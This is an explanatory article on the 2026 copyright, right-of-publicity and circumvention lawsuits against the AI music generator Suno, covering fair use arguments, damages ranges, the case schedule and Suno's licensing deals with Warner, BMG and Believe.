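# The November 2026 Elvis Presley and Eminem lawsuits and Suno's wider legal battles

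## The November 2026 lawsuits and the three rights in a song

On 6 November 2026, two groups of music owners sued Suno, whose software generates songs with artificial intelligence, in the US District Court for the Northern District of California. The businesses that control Elvis Presley's name, image and voice filed one case together with several music publishers. Eight Mile Style, a publisher that owns rights in many of Eminem's songs, filed the other. Both groups accuse Suno of copying songs without permission, but only the Presley plaintiffs claim rights in a singer's voice.

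They base that claim on Tennessee's ELVIS Act, a 2024 law against unauthorised use of performers' voices, including AI imitations, as Henderson reported in *Elvis Presley estate shakes up licensing, copyright lawsuit against AI music generator* (2026). Eminem is not a plaintiff in the other case, according to The Express Tribune's *Elvis Presley rights holders and Eminem's publisher sue AI music generator Suno* (2026). Eight Mile Style amended its complaint later in November and now accuses Suno of stealing the rapper's voice and likeness, but it brings no separate claim over either, according to Klein's *Eight Mile Style Adds 108 Tracks to Suno Suit, Calls Denials 'False'* (2026). This is consistent with the publisher's position, since publishers own songs, not singers' identities. The claims in both cases are so far only allegations.

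### What Suno sells

Suno, based in Cambridge, Massachusetts, generates complete songs with singing, instruments and production. Users can describe what they want, such as a slow country ballad about a night train, or paste in their own lyrics. The v6 models, launched in 2026, also accept audio, images and video, according to Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG*, and users can then ask in ordinary words for a change to a single lyric or chorus. A version called v6-mini is free, and another, v6-wild, is meant for musicians who want less predictable results.

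Suno says it does not allow prompts for specific artists' names or songs, and that outside firms help it screen the audio and lyrics users upload. The plaintiffs dispute how well this works. Eight Mile Style, for instance, alleges that users get around the block by describing a style instead of naming a rapper, according to The Source's *Eminem's Publisher Sues AI Platform Suno for Over $40 Million* (2026).

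Suno says more than 100 million people have used its service. Axios also reports more than 2 million paying subscribers and annual recurring revenue above $300 million as of February 2026, or roughly $150 a year per subscriber. Investors valued Suno at $5.4 billion in June. A dataset from a breach of the company's systems contained more than 55 million unique email addresses, as Varvaris reported in *Suno Confirms Breach That Reportedly Impacted 55.3 Million Users* (2026). This is only a partial outside check on the number of users, since email addresses don't correspond exactly to people, but it suggests that the company's figure is plausible.

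### How a music model works, and where claims attach

Music generators differ in design and Suno keeps much of its own private, but the general method is well known. A developer first needs audio, often millions of tracks, and accompanying text such as titles, artists' names, genres and lyrics. Downloading a track makes a copy of it, called a "training copy" in these disputes, and copyright law restricts unauthorised copying. Streaming services provide audio for listening, not keeping, and saving a permanent copy anyway is called stream ripping. If the developer bypassed a technical lock to do this, the owner may have a claim for the bypass as well as for the copy. The Source reports that Eight Mile Style alleges Suno took tracks and lyrics from platforms including YouTube Music, Deezer and Genius.

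The developer then stores the files on its servers. Engineers cut them to length, discard the poor ones and convert the sound into compact strings of numbers that take less computing power to process than raw audio. Each stored version may count as another copy. Conversion can also remove data attached to a file, such as the song's title and owner, and deliberately removing that data is a separate violation of US law in some circumstances.

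Developers have reason to keep some of the data, and this has led to a different kind of claim. A group of musicians including the singer-songwriter Jason Isbell sued Suno in 2026 over the use of their identities. According to Complete Music Update (2026), they allege that Suno's training pairs a musician's name with recordings that contain that musician's vocal and instrumental traits, so that the model learns to associate the two. On this theory, Suno misuses their identities during training, before any user asks for a song.

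During training, the software receives part of a track along with its description and predicts what is missing. In some designs this is the next fraction of a second, and in others it is the clean sound underneath added noise. The software compares its prediction with the real audio and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine the model's behaviour, so that the next prediction is slightly closer. After enough rounds, the parameters capture patterns of rhythm, harmony, pronunciation and vocal tone. They are not a library of audio files in the ordinary sense, but a model can still reproduce passages from its training data, particularly ones that appeared many times. How much of any given song can be recovered is a question of fact that the parties to a lawsuit can dispute. The main legal dispute at this step is whether the developer needed permission to train on the songs at all.

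When a user types a prompt, the model converts the words into numbers and builds a new sequence of sound codes, which a decoder turns into audio. The process is partly random, so the same prompt can give a different song each time. The output may infringe copyright if it repeats protected melody or lyrics. Eight Mile Style says that one Suno track reproduced the words of Eminem's "Lose Yourself" exactly. An output may also lead to an identity claim if people recognise the singer, even if every word and note is new.

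Finally, Suno sells subscriptions. This matters to identity claims because the state laws in question mostly cover commercial use. It also matters to copyright claims because a court will ask whether the defendant copied for profit and whether the product competes with the songs used to make it.

### The composition, the recording and the right of publicity

A composition is a song's melody and lyrics, regardless of who performs it. Federal copyright law protects it from the moment someone writes it down or records it. The songwriters own it at first and commonly sign some or all of it over to a publisher, a company that owns or manages compositions and collects the money they earn. To win an infringement case, the owner must prove that it holds a valid copyright and that the defendant copied protected material. If the claim concerns an AI output, the owner normally proves copying by showing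 that the defendant had access to the song and that the two works are substantially similar in their protected parts. Copyright does not protect a genre, a tempo or a common chord sequence. If the claim concerns a training copy, similarity is easy to show because the file contains the entire song, but it is difficult to prove that the developer had the file.

The recording is one fixed performance of the song, which the industry calls the master. A record label usually owns it, although some artists keep their own. The Copyright Act also protects recordings, but less broadly than compositions. Under section 114, the owner can object only to a use of the actual sounds on the recording. This right doesn't prevent anyone from making a new recording that imitates the old one, however closely. A label therefore has a weak claim against a Suno track that merely resembles a hit, but a much stronger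 one over an alleged training copy, which contains the actual sounds. These limits apply to Universal and Sony, the record companies that filed the *First Amended Complaint* (2026) against Suno in Massachusetts.

The right of publicity gives people control over the commercial use of their name, image, likeness and voice, regardless of authorship. It comes from state law, so its terms vary by state. FindLaw lists Illinois and New York statutes and a right developed by California judges among the grounds of the Isbell suit. The performer normally holds the right, but in some states, including Tennessee, it can survive the performer's death and pass to heirs or a company. This makes it possible to sue over the voice of Elvis Presley, who died in 1977. The plaintiff generally has to prove that the defendant used an identifiable part of the person's identity without consent and gained some commercial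 advantage from it. California's judge-made right also requires proof of resulting harm.

*Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988) shows how separate this right is from copyright. An advertising agency got permission to use a composition in a car advertisement and hired a former backing singer of Bette Midler's to imitate her on a new recording. Although nobody had infringed a copyright, the federal appeals court for the western states allowed Midler to sue, holding that deliberately imitating a famous singer's distinctive voice to sell a product is a wrong under California law.

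The rights in "Lose Yourself", which Eminem released with the film *8 Mile* in 2002, are split among different owners. Eight Mile Style lists the composition among its 269 works in the Suno case. The recording came out on Shady Records and Interscope, a Universal label, so a claim over the master belongs to the record company's side rather than Eight Mile Style. A claim over Eminem's voice belongs to him. If a Suno user generated a track with the lyrics of "Lose Yourself" in a stranger's voice over an unfamiliar beat, Eight Mile Style would have a claim over the output and Universal probably would not. If the track instead had entirely new words and music but a voice that listeners took for Eminem's, Eminem, who has not sued, would have the best claim.

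Eight Mile Style has already won a case of the first kind, though it did not involve AI. The New Zealand National Party used a piece of stock music called "Eminem Esque" in its advertising for the 2014 election, and in 2017 the country's High Court held that the track copied a substantial part of "Lose Yourself". The advertising used neither Eminem's recording nor his voice, so the case rested on the composition alone.

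Defendants can also use this division of rights. When the labels sued in 2024, they pointed to Suno outputs that resembled "Johnny B. Goode". Suno replied that BMG Rights Management and Music Services own the composition and that neither was a plaintiff, according to *Copyright Law's Nuances Pose Challenges to AI Music Suits*. By that argument, if the resemblance was in the melody and lyrics, the labels were suing over a right they did not own.

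Because the rights are divided, a label's licence covers only the recordings that the label controls, and a developer may still need the publisher's permission for the song on the same audio file. Music Business Worldwide's *Jason Isbell and David Lowery are suing Suno in a class action* reports that Isbell and the other musicians also argue that a record company's authority to license a recording does not by itself include the right to license the performer's identity. Whether a label has that right may depend on what the artist signed.

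### Fair use

The Express Tribune reports that Suno has mainly relied on fair use to answer copyright claims. This defence, set out in section 107 of the Copyright Act, permits some copying without a licence. The defendant has to prove it, and the judge weighs four factors together, none of which has a fixed weight.

- The purpose and character of the use. Courts ask whether it is commercial and whether it is "transformative", meaning that it serves a new purpose and does not simply replace the original. A developer can say that it copies songs to extract general patterns. A music owner can say that the end product is more music, for the same listeners.
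- The nature of the copyrighted work. Creative works such as songs receive stronger protection than factual ones, so this factor tends to favour the owners, though it seldom decides a case.
- The amount taken. Training normally uses whole tracks. Courts have sometimes accepted the copying of entire works where the new purpose required it.
- The effect on the market for the original, including the market for licences. Suno's agreements with Warner, BMG and Believe give the plaintiffs something to point to here, since they suggest that companies will pay for training rights.

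How the developer acquired its copies can matter as much as what it did with them. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training a language model on books was fair use but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. Other judges do not have to follow a trial court's decision, and this one concerned books rather than songs. Still, the ruling probably helps explain why the plaintiffs suing Suno focus so much on stream ripping.

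Fair use is a defence to copyright infringement but not to a claim under a state's right of publicity, so Suno would need other arguments against the Presley plaintiffs' voice claims. It might invoke freedom of speech, or pre-emption, the rule that federal copyright law displaces equivalent state-law claims.

### Circumvention and rights information

Two further claims come from the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. One is a circumvention claim, under section 1201 of US copyright law, which alleges that someone bypassed a technical protection on a work. Universal and Sony sought to add one to their case in 2025, accusing Suno of defeating the measures YouTube uses to block unauthorised downloads. Suno objected that the labels were confusing "accessing" songs with "copying" them, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Song Generator Objects to Labels' Request to Add Piracy Claim* (2025).

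The objection has a basis in the statute. Section 1201 forbids people to bypass a lock that controls access to a work. It does not forbid them to bypass a lock that only prevents copying, although it does forbid trade in tools for doing so. Anyone can listen to a song on YouTube, so a defendant can argue that the site's protections control copying and not access. The plaintiffs reply that the public has access to a stream, but not to the underlying file.

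Music owners have good reason to bring a circumvention claim, because it may survive even if a court finds that training is fair use, which would defeat much of an ordinary copyright case. The appeals court that covers California held in *MDY Industries v. Blizzard* (2010) that bypassing an access control can break the law even where no copyright infringement follows. The court left open whether fair use could ever be a defence to circumvention.

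A rights-information claim under section 1202 concerns the data that identifies a work and its owner, such as the title, the writer's name or the terms of use. Removing or altering that data without permission is unlawful only if the defendant did so intentionally and knew, or had reason to know, that this would help or hide infringement. The second condition is often harder to prove, because a developer whose software routinely strips the data from millions of files will say it was not thinking about infringement.

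### What a plaintiff can recover

A copyright owner may claim its actual losses and the infringer's profits, or may instead choose statutory damages, which require no proof of loss and fall within ranges that Congress set in Title 17 of the US Code. The actual loss would be very hard to calculate for a song that was one file among millions, so these ranges matter greatly in practice.

| Claim | Section | Range | Unit |
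|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright infringement | 504(c) | $750 to $30,000, or up to $150,000 if wilful | Each work infringed |
| Circumvention | 1203(c)(3)(A) | $200 to $2,500 | Each act |
| Removing or altering rights information | 1203(c)(3)(B) | $2,500 to $25,000 | Each violation |

A defendant who copies one song a thousand times faces only one infringement award for that song, though the judge or jury can set a higher amount within the range. To qualify for an award, the owner must generally have registered the copyright before the infringement began. State law governs damages for misuse of a voice, so the federal range does not apply to them.

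Damages for Eight Mile Style's 269 compositions would range from $201,750 at the minimum to about $8.1 million at the ordinary maximum. The $40.35 million that The Source reports is the figure for wilful infringement of every composition at the highest rate. Klein gives the claim as $47.7 million. The difference is likely due to one circumvention and one rights-information violation for each song, which at the maximum would add just under $7.4 million. Both totals are maximums, and a court could find for the publisher on every song and still award a small fraction of either.

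### The stages of a US civil case

A lawsuit begins with a complaint, in which the plaintiff alleges what happened and which laws the defendant broke. The defendant can answer it point by point or first file a motion to dismiss. To decide that motion, the judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks only whether they plausibly amount to a breach of the law. If a claim survives, the judge has found it legally plausible but has not yet tested the evidence.

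In 2026, a judge let independent recording artists proceed with their copyright and Digital Millennium Copyright Act claims against Suno but found their claim under a Tennessee consumer protection statute deficient, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Justice v. Suno, Inc* (2026). The decision did not establish that Suno had copied their music unlawfully.

Discovery comes next. Each side must hand over relevant documents and data and make witnesses available for questioning under oath. In an AI case, this may give the plaintiffs their first direct view of the training data. Either side can then ask for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. The judge grants it only if the evidence shows no genuine dispute about any important fact and the law favours the side that asked. Summary judgment can end a claim or settle a central question such as fair use, subject to appeal. If important facts remain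 in dispute, the case goes to trial unless the parties settle first, as most do.

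## Universal and Sony's lawsuits over recordings

The longest-running case against Suno concerns only recordings. On 24 June 2024 the three biggest record companies, Universal Music Group, Sony Music and Warner Music Group, sued Suno in the federal court in Massachusetts. They also sued a rival music generator, Udio, in New York. Warner settled with Suno in November 2025 and granted it a licence. Universal and Sony ("the labels") continued the case, and in September 2026 they filed another over roughly a hundred times as many recordings. Suno has admitted a good deal about what it copied and how, but no court has decided whether the copying was unlawful.

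### Working out what Suno had copied

Two months before they sued, the labels asked Suno for a list of everything it had used to build its models. Suno refused, calling its training data "confidential business information", according to the *First Amended Complaint*. The labels therefore had to infer what was in the data from the songs Suno generated.

The labels took a famous recording, entered its decade, genre, type of singer and lyrics, and compared the output with the original. For Chuck Berry's "Johnny B. Goode", the prompt asked for 1950s rock and roll in a twelve-bar blues form with an energetic male singer and guitarist. The labels list 29 outputs that they consider similar. One has the distinctive rhythm of Berry's chorus and the same melodic shape on the words "go Johnny, go, go". Another prompt, "1954 rock and roll bill haley comets", named the performers, and the resulting track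 opened with four lines very close to "Rock Around the Clock". The labels printed the scores side by side and marked the matching notes in red.

The labels supplied the lyrics in these tests, so only the tune and rhythm are evidence of copying, and both are part of the composition rather than of a particular recording. Many musicians have recorded "Johnny B. Goode", and a model could have learned its melody from any of those versions. The tests suggest that Suno trained on the song, but they don't establish that it trained on Universal's recording of Berry. The labels also acknowledge that their method works only sometimes.

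Another output is harder to explain away because it began with the tag of the producer CashMoneyAP, whom the prompt had not mentioned. A tag is a short signature sound that producers put on their recordings so that fans recognise their work. Other musicians have little reason to copy a tag, so a model that reproduces one has very likely trained on recordings that contain it.

The labels compiled an illustrative list of recordings in this way, and also drew on some soundalikes that journalists had reported. UMG and Sony Music's *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Leave to Amend* (2026) now puts the list at 560 recordings and notes that the original also included Warner's.

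Suno's August 2024 answer to the lawsuit made the tests less important. Suno said its model had trained on tens of millions of recordings, which "presumably included recordings whose rights are owned by the Plaintiffs". Suno did not identify the recordings, but its statement removed most of the doubt that they included the labels' music.

The labels have since overstated what Suno admitted in that answer. In May 2026 they told the court that Suno "has now admitted to widespread copyright infringement". Suno has admitted copying, but says it was fair use and therefore not infringement. In the same filing, the labels also treated the answer as a concession that they own rights in all of the tens of millions of recordings, though Suno said only that some of them were presumably theirs.

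The labels also want to show that Suno knew it was breaking the law, since a court can award much more for wilful infringement. They rely partly on Antonio Rodriguez, an early investor, who told *Rolling Stone* in 2024 that he probably would not have invested if Suno had started out with label deals, and that the company needed to make its product "without the constraints". The remarks are awkward for Suno, but they came from an investor, and they are consistent with a sincere belief that training was legal and that the labels would sue anyway.

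### Section 114(b) and the right to imitate a recording

The labels emphasize the soundalikes but do not accuse Suno of infringing their copyrights by generating them, because section 114(b) of the Copyright Act lets anyone imitate a recording without using its actual sounds. A recording's copyright owner controls remixes and other rearrangements of those sounds, but not a recording made entirely from independently produced sounds.

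Congress adopted this rule in the 1970s, when record companies were mainly worried about pirates copying their tapes. A producer can hire a band to reproduce every note of Jerry Lee Lewis's "Great Balls of Fire," and Universal, which owns the recording, has no claim.

A Suno output is also newly generated sound, so the company can argue that section 114(b) protects it in the same way. A label could answer that Congress had human musicians in mind, or that a track is not "independent" of a recording that helped to set the model's parameters. A model might also reproduce a passage so exactly that the output amounts to a copy of the original sounds. The labels say they are not presently alleging that outputs infringe, unless discovery shows that the outputs "directly or indirectly recapture" parts of the recordings, a phrase taken from section 114(b). Independent musicians suing Suno before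 the same judge have made a claim over outputs, and it survived a motion to dismiss in August 2026.

The labels' infringement claims therefore concern the training copies. On this theory, the infringement was complete when Suno made the copies, whether or not the model ever produced soundalikes or had filters to block them.

The claims come in two counts because some of the music was recorded before 15 February 1972. Federal copyright did not cover those recordings, and Congress gave them comparable protection only in 2018. Their owners file schedules with the Copyright Office instead of registering each recording. Most of the songs in the labels' published tests, including "Johnny B. Goode", are in this group.

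### Fair use when the product is music

Suno's main defence is that its training was fair use. According to *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (2026), a summary by PayAuthors, a website that tracks AI copyright filings, Suno argues that any copying took place in a back-end process that the public never saw and that served to make a new product. Courts have accepted similar arguments before. In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), a federal appeals court allowed Accolade, a games company, to copy Sega's code to learn how to make compatible games. Accolade made the copies to get at unprotected information, and its customers never received them.

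The labels reply that Suno copied music to make more music. They cite *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023), in which the Supreme Court held that a commercial use with much the same purpose as the original is less likely to be fair use. Suno advertised that an early model could make "radio-quality music", and it lets paying users put their tracks on streaming services. The labels argue that Suno's only reason to train on their recordings was to generate competing ones.

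Much depends on whether the judge considers the purpose of the training or the purpose of the finished product. Earlier American rulings on AI training differ partly because the judges approached this choice differently and partly because the products differed.

In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, decided in February 2025, Judge Stephanos Bibas rejected fair use. Ross had used editorial summaries from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database, to build a competing search tool for lawyers. Bibas found that the tool served the same purpose as Westlaw. The ruling helps the labels, although Ross's tool found existing court opinions and did not generate anything. The federal appeals court for the Third Circuit agreed in June 2025 to hear an early appeal, but its decisions do not bind judges in Massachusetts.

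Two California rulings from June 2025 went the other way. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the ruling on books described earlier, Judge William Alsup called the training "spectacularly" transformative. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in a case brought by authors. Suno has relied on both, but Music Business Worldwide's *Why a fight over 61,000 recordings could shape the future* points out that the reasoning may not apply to music. Alsup emphasized that the model's output did not resemble the authors' books, whereas the labels say Suno's tracks compete with the recordings it trained on.

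*Bartz* is also unlikely to lead to a higher court ruling, because Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the claims over its library of pirated books. By late October 2025, Alsup had preliminarily approved a payment of roughly $3,100 for each of 482,460 works, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *The U.S. copyright lawsuits against AI companies continue unabated* (2025). The settlement was about how Anthropic got the books, so it does not show what a court would award for training on lawfully acquired ones.

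### Market dilution and lost licence fees

The labels probably have their best chance on the fourth fair use factor, harm to the market for the original. Their broadest argument, market dilution, is that a generator can harm a recording without copying any particular part of it, by producing so much competing music that the original earns less. Streaming services typically divide a pool of money according to plays, so every play of a generated track reduces the share left for everyone else.

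Alsup and Chhabria disagreed about whether this kind of harm counts. Alsup compared the argument to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would lead to more competing books. Chhabria thought this was a poor comparison because one person with a model can produce an enormous number of works very quickly. He wrote that dilution would often defeat a fair use defence, and included songs among the works that AI could flood the market with. Meta won *Kadrey* because the authors had barely argued the point and had offered no useful evidence for it, but Chhabria's reasoning helps the labels. The US Copyright Office also supported the dilution theory in a May 2025 report, though the report does not bind courts.

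Section 114(b) gives Suno an argument that Meta did not have, which is that if Congress decided anyone may imitate a recording, competition from imitations is not a harm that the recording copyright is meant to prevent. The labels can answer that the legal question is the effect of the unlicensed copying, and that Suno could not produce imitations on this scale without it. A soundalike band can imitate a recording without first copying millions of files. Both positions are reasonable, and the judges in the three earlier rulings did not have to choose between them.

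The labels will also need better evidence than they have published so far. They have cited a report by the streaming service Deezer that AI tracks made up more than half of its daily new uploads in July 2026, according to PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026). That figure covers every AI music generator, and it counts uploads rather than plays, so it includes tracks that nobody hears and that take no money from anyone. To prove dilution, the labels would have to show that people are listening to Suno's music instead of theirs, or that it is taking a measurable part of their royalties.

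The labels' other argument on this factor is that they lose licence fees. They already license recordings to streaming services, fitness companies and games, and say that Suno's conduct threatens both that business and a future market for AI training licences. Suno's deal with Warner suggests that such a market exists. But Alsup and Chhabria both declined to count lost training fees because the argument is circular. A developer owes a fee only if training is not fair use, which is what the court must decide. Bibas did count the potential market for training data, so how much the Warner deal matters as evidence depends on which approach the Massachusetts court takes.

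The labels have nevertheless tried to obtain the terms of Suno's agreement with Warner Music. Magistrate Judge Paul Levenson sided with Suno, which wanted to keep them private. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno fights to keep Warner Music settlement terms away from UMG* reports that the labels asked the trial judge to overrule him, arguing that the agreement is a continuing commercial partnership and not merely a settlement.

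### Suno's copyright misuse defence

Suno also accuses the labels of copyright misuse. Under this doctrine, a court can refuse to enforce a copyright while its owner is using it to control something the copyright does not cover. The leading case, *Lasercomb v. Reynolds* (1990), involved a software company whose licence barred customers from developing competing programs for 99 years. Not every federal appeals court has adopted the defence, and defendants rarely win with it.

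Suno and Udio both brought up the labels' hold on the music industry when they answered the lawsuits in August 2024, according to Law360's *UMG Recordings, Inc. et al v. Suno, Inc. et al*. Suno now alleges that the labels are trying to extend a monopoly over music. The strongest version of this argument would draw on section 114(b), which gives recording owners no right to stop imitations. A lawsuit that uses training copies to shut down a source of imitations could be an attempt to gain that right indirectly. The argument's weakness is that the labels clearly have the right to control copies of their recordings, and suing to enforce it is not normally misuse.

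For its defence, Suno wants a witness from Apple, which is not a party to the case, to testify about Apple's licensing talks with Universal and Sony and about whether Apple Music could operate without their catalogues. Apple asked a California court in October 2026 to block the demand, calling it irrelevant and overbroad. Suno then dropped its demand for live testimony on five of its nine topics, and the court set a hearing for 1 December (Boles, 2026, *Apple fights Suno deposition demand ahead of December 1 hearing*).

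According to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to make Apple sit for a deposition* (2026), Suno argues that Apple's evidence would be relevant to market harm as well as misuse, and is also interested in Apple's data on streaming fraud. That data could strengthen or weaken the dilution argument. If bots account for many of the plays of AI tracks, the raw numbers overstate how many real listeners the labels have lost, but fraudulent plays can still take money from the royalty pool.

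### YouTube's rolling cipher

Suno told the labels in May 2025 that it had downloaded audio from YouTube with open-source tools such as YT-DL and YT-DLP. In September, weeks after Anthropic agreed to settle claims over pirated books, the labels asked to add a circumvention claim. Judge F. Dennis Saylor IV allowed it on 18 August 2026, and the labels filed the amended complaint a week later, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Judge clears UMG and Sony to accuse Suno of pirating YouTube*.

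The claim depends on how YouTube delivers a video. The address a viewer sees is for a web page, while the audio and video are in a separate file with its own hidden address. YouTube encrypts that address with a formula that it changes from time to time, and the labels call this the "rolling cipher". They say the cipher prevents outsiders from going directly to the file and saving it, and that Suno's tools defeated it.

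Suno's main response is that YouTube's protection controls copying, not access. Under the statute, a measure controls access if it normally requires a person to apply some information or process, with the copyright owner's authority, to gain access to the work. The labels can argue that the cipher fits this description because nobody can reach the file without solving it. Suno can argue that every web browser solves it automatically when somebody presses play, without asking for a password or payment. A download tool that follows the instructions YouTube sends to all browsers would look less like circumvention than one that breaks the encryption by some other means.

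Saylor found the labels' claim plausible but did not decide who is right. He wrote that a final answer "will require a developed factual record" on how the cipher and the tools work. He noted that the tools might reach the audio through authorised means or might bypass the protection altogether. Two days later, he relied on this ruling to let independent musicians pursue the same claim.

In New York, Judge Alvin Hellerstein had similarly refused to dismiss Sony's circumvention claim against Udio in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sony Copyright Suit Survives AI Music Generator's Dismissal Bid* (2026). Udio had also argued that YouTube's system controls copying, not access. The two decisions are encouraging for the labels, but both judges had to assume that the allegations were true.

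Suno repeated its admission about YT-DLP in October 2026, in its answer to the labels' newer lawsuit, but denied that using the tool was unlawful. It also disputed what YouTube intended the technology to do and argued that the labels have no standing to bring the claim. PayAuthors does not detail the standing argument, but an obvious basis would be that the cipher belongs to YouTube, which has not joined the lawsuit. The law allows anyone injured by a violation to sue, so the labels would have to show that bypassing YouTube's protection injured them.

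The circumvention claim is worth much less than the infringement claims. If the court counted one act of circumvention for each of the 560 recordings, the maximum would be $1.4 million, compared with $84 million for wilful infringement. The labels argue that the circumvention claim would survive even if training was fair use. They cite *Green v. Department of Justice*, a 2024 decision by the federal appeals court in Washington, for the principle that fair use does not entitle people to get a work by whatever technique they prefer.

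### The attempt to add 61,026 recordings

During the circumvention dispute, the labels were also trying to find out which recordings Suno had used. Suno kept its training data in a secure room at its lawyers' office, where the labels' experts began to inspect it in April 2025. There were too many files to check by ear, so the labels proposed using Audible Magic, a service that identifies recordings by their audio "fingerprints". Suno was already using Audible Magic to screen songs its users uploaded.

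The experts planned to fingerprint every file and send the fingerprints to Audible Magic to compare with its database. Suno objected to sending them out, citing security. Levenson was sceptical of that concern and suggested a compromise at a hearing in July 2025, but the two sides did not agree on a process until October. The experts then spent two weeks in the secure room and finished the comparison on 2 January 2026. According to the labels, it matched Suno's files to millions of recordings that Universal, Sony or their affiliates had supplied to Audible Magic.

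The fingerprint matches are much better evidence than the prompts of 2024 because a fingerprint identifies a particular recording and not just a song, which deals with the problem of cover versions. A match doesn't prove that the labels own the copyright, so they had to check that separately. Sony staff looked up registration certificates, found the standard code for each recording in an internal database and compared the codes with the matches by hand. The exact size of the training set is still not public. Suno asked the court to keep the number secret, and the labels objected that it had already admitted to tens of millions, according to Music Business Worldwide's *UMG and Sony urge court to reject Suno's bid*.

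On 21 May 2026 the labels asked to add 61,026 of the matched recordings to their case. This would have raised the theoretical maximum damages for infringement from $84 million to more than $9 billion. Suno accused them of following a "standard playbook" in which music companies sue over a few works, wait until discovery is nearly over and then expand the case enormously. It said the change would delay a decision on fair use. The labels blamed the delay on Suno's refusal to say what it had copied. They suggested the court could decide fair use first and leave proof of ownership for later.

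A ruling in the Udio case gave Suno some help. On 29 June, Hellerstein refused to let Sony add 30,442 recordings to that case, saying this would create new disputes near the end of document discovery. Suno sent the decision to Saylor three days later.

Saylor reached the same conclusion on 18 August, the day he allowed the circumvention claim. He wrote that "the magnitude of the alleged infringement is not a defense", but that adding so many works would make the case slower and more complicated. He said fair use was likely to resolve the main issue, and Suno was entitled to a timely decision on it. The labels could sue separately over the other recordings, he said, and that case would probably be assigned to him.

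### The second lawsuit

The labels took up that suggestion on 18 September 2026. Universal, its subsidiary Capitol Records, Sony and nine Sony affiliates sued over 60,202 recordings, slightly fewer than they had tried to add. As in the 2024 case, they claim circumvention and infringement of both newer recordings and those made before 1972. They also allege that Suno found a roundabout way to train its latest v6 models on unlicensed music (Campbell, 2026, *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright*). The court assigned the case to Saylor.

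In its answer of 20 October, Suno admits that it trained its models on millions of recordings. The company says it does not know whether the labels own the 60,202 recordings on their list. Besides its fair use and misuse defenses, it argues that some of the registrations are invalid and that the labels sued too late.

The argument that the labels sued too late may matter more here than in the 2024 case. A copyright owner has three years to sue, and many courts start counting when the owner discovered the infringement or should have discovered it. Suno launched in July 2023, more than three years before the September 2026 lawsuit. The labels told the court in May that they had suspected large-scale copying when Suno launched, and Suno could use that statement against them. They can reply that suspecting copying is different from knowing which recordings Suno had copied, and that Suno kept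 this information from them. Any copies Suno made after September 2023 would fall within the three years regardless.

On 30 October Suno asked Saylor to pause the new lawsuit until he rules on fair use in the 2024 one. It argued that the two cases have the same claims, facts and defences, and that the earlier one may settle whether market dilution counts and whether the law covers the rolling cipher, according to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026). Suno says it is preserving the relevant data in the meantime. The request has a good chance of succeeding, since Saylor wrote in August that a parallel case could wait for the fair use ruling.

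The additional recordings would still matter despite a pause. If Suno lost on fair use in the 2024 case, it would struggle to defend the same training before the same judge, and its potential liability would be about $9 billion instead of $84 million. It would then face heavy pressure to settle. If Suno won, most of the newer lawsuit would probably fail, apart from the circumvention claim.

### When a court could decide fair use

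Saylor has postponed the deadlines in the 2024 case more than once. The dates in the table come from Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Saylor grants amended scheduling order in Suno case* (2025), Music Business Worldwide and PayAuthors. Dispositive motions include requests for summary judgment, and both sides expect to file such requests on fair use.

| Schedule | End of fact discovery | Dispositive motions due |
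|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 6 March 2026 | 14 August 2026 |
| Mid-2026 | 30 September 2026 | 9 April 2027 |
| 30 October 2026 | 20 November 2026, for the circumvention claim | 22 June 2027 |

Before then, the parties have to exchange expert witness reports, with the first due on 28 January 2027. The witnesses will probably include economists on market dilution and engineers on the rolling cipher.

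The June deadline is for filing motions, and Saylor has no deadline for ruling on them. Each side will need time to respond to the other's motion, and he may hold a hearing. The judges in *Bartz* and *Kadrey* ruled about three months after receiving the motions, and similar timing here would mean a decision in the autumn of 2027. Saylor took about eleven months to decide whether the labels could add their circumvention claim, and a similar wait would push the fair use ruling into the spring of 2028.

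Even after that ruling, the case might need a jury trial to resolve disputed facts, such as whether Suno's tracks take listeners away from the labels' recordings. The losing side could also appeal to the First Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Massachusetts, and an appeal would normally add a year or more.

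## Suno's licences with Warner, BMG and Believe

Suno has been signing licences while it waits for a ruling on fair use. It made deals with Warner Music Group in November 2025, BMG in August 2026 and the French music company Believe in September 2026. None of these companies has published its contract or disclosed the sums involved. Most of what is known comes from Suno and its partners' own announcements and interviews, in which they have said much more about planned products than about legal terms.

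### Warner Music Group

On 25 November 2025, Warner Music Group (2025) announced a partnership with Suno that "also settles previous litigation between the companies". Suno agreed to launch licensed models in 2026 and withdraw its existing models. It also bought Songkick, a concert-listings service, from Warner.

Warner owns record labels and a large music publisher, Warner Chappell, which has more than a million copyrights. According to the announcement, artists and songwriters will control whether and how new AI-generated music uses their names, images, likenesses, voices and compositions, but the list does not include recordings. Suno's chief product officer, Jack Brody, later said that Warner "has basically figured out which music to hand over" for training, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno launches v6 AI music models*. A singer on a Warner label can therefore refuse to let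 Suno's users make songs with her voice, but she may not be able to keep her recordings out of the training data.

It is also unclear whether Warner licensed Warner Chappell's compositions for training. Warner's chief executive, Robert Kyncl, has told staff that songwriters as well as artists will share in the revenue, which suggests at least some of the money is for compositions.

The settlement ended Warner's part in the 2024 case, which was about recordings. The companies have not published the release, the part of the settlement in which Warner gives up its claims. Nobody outside the deal knows whether it covers Warner Chappell's compositions, or whether Suno paid a lump sum for its past training. Schwarzkopp (2026) pointed out in *Universal Music und Sony Music klagen auch gegen neues Suno-Modell* that the terms were still secret ten months after the announcement.

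### BMG

BMG is also both a publisher and a record company. It signed with Suno in August 2026, according to Music Week's *Suno rolls out new generation of AI music models*, but almost nothing else about the agreement is public. The companies have not disclosed whether it covers recordings, compositions or both, whether artists and songwriters have to consent, or whether BMG gave up any claims over Suno's earlier models.

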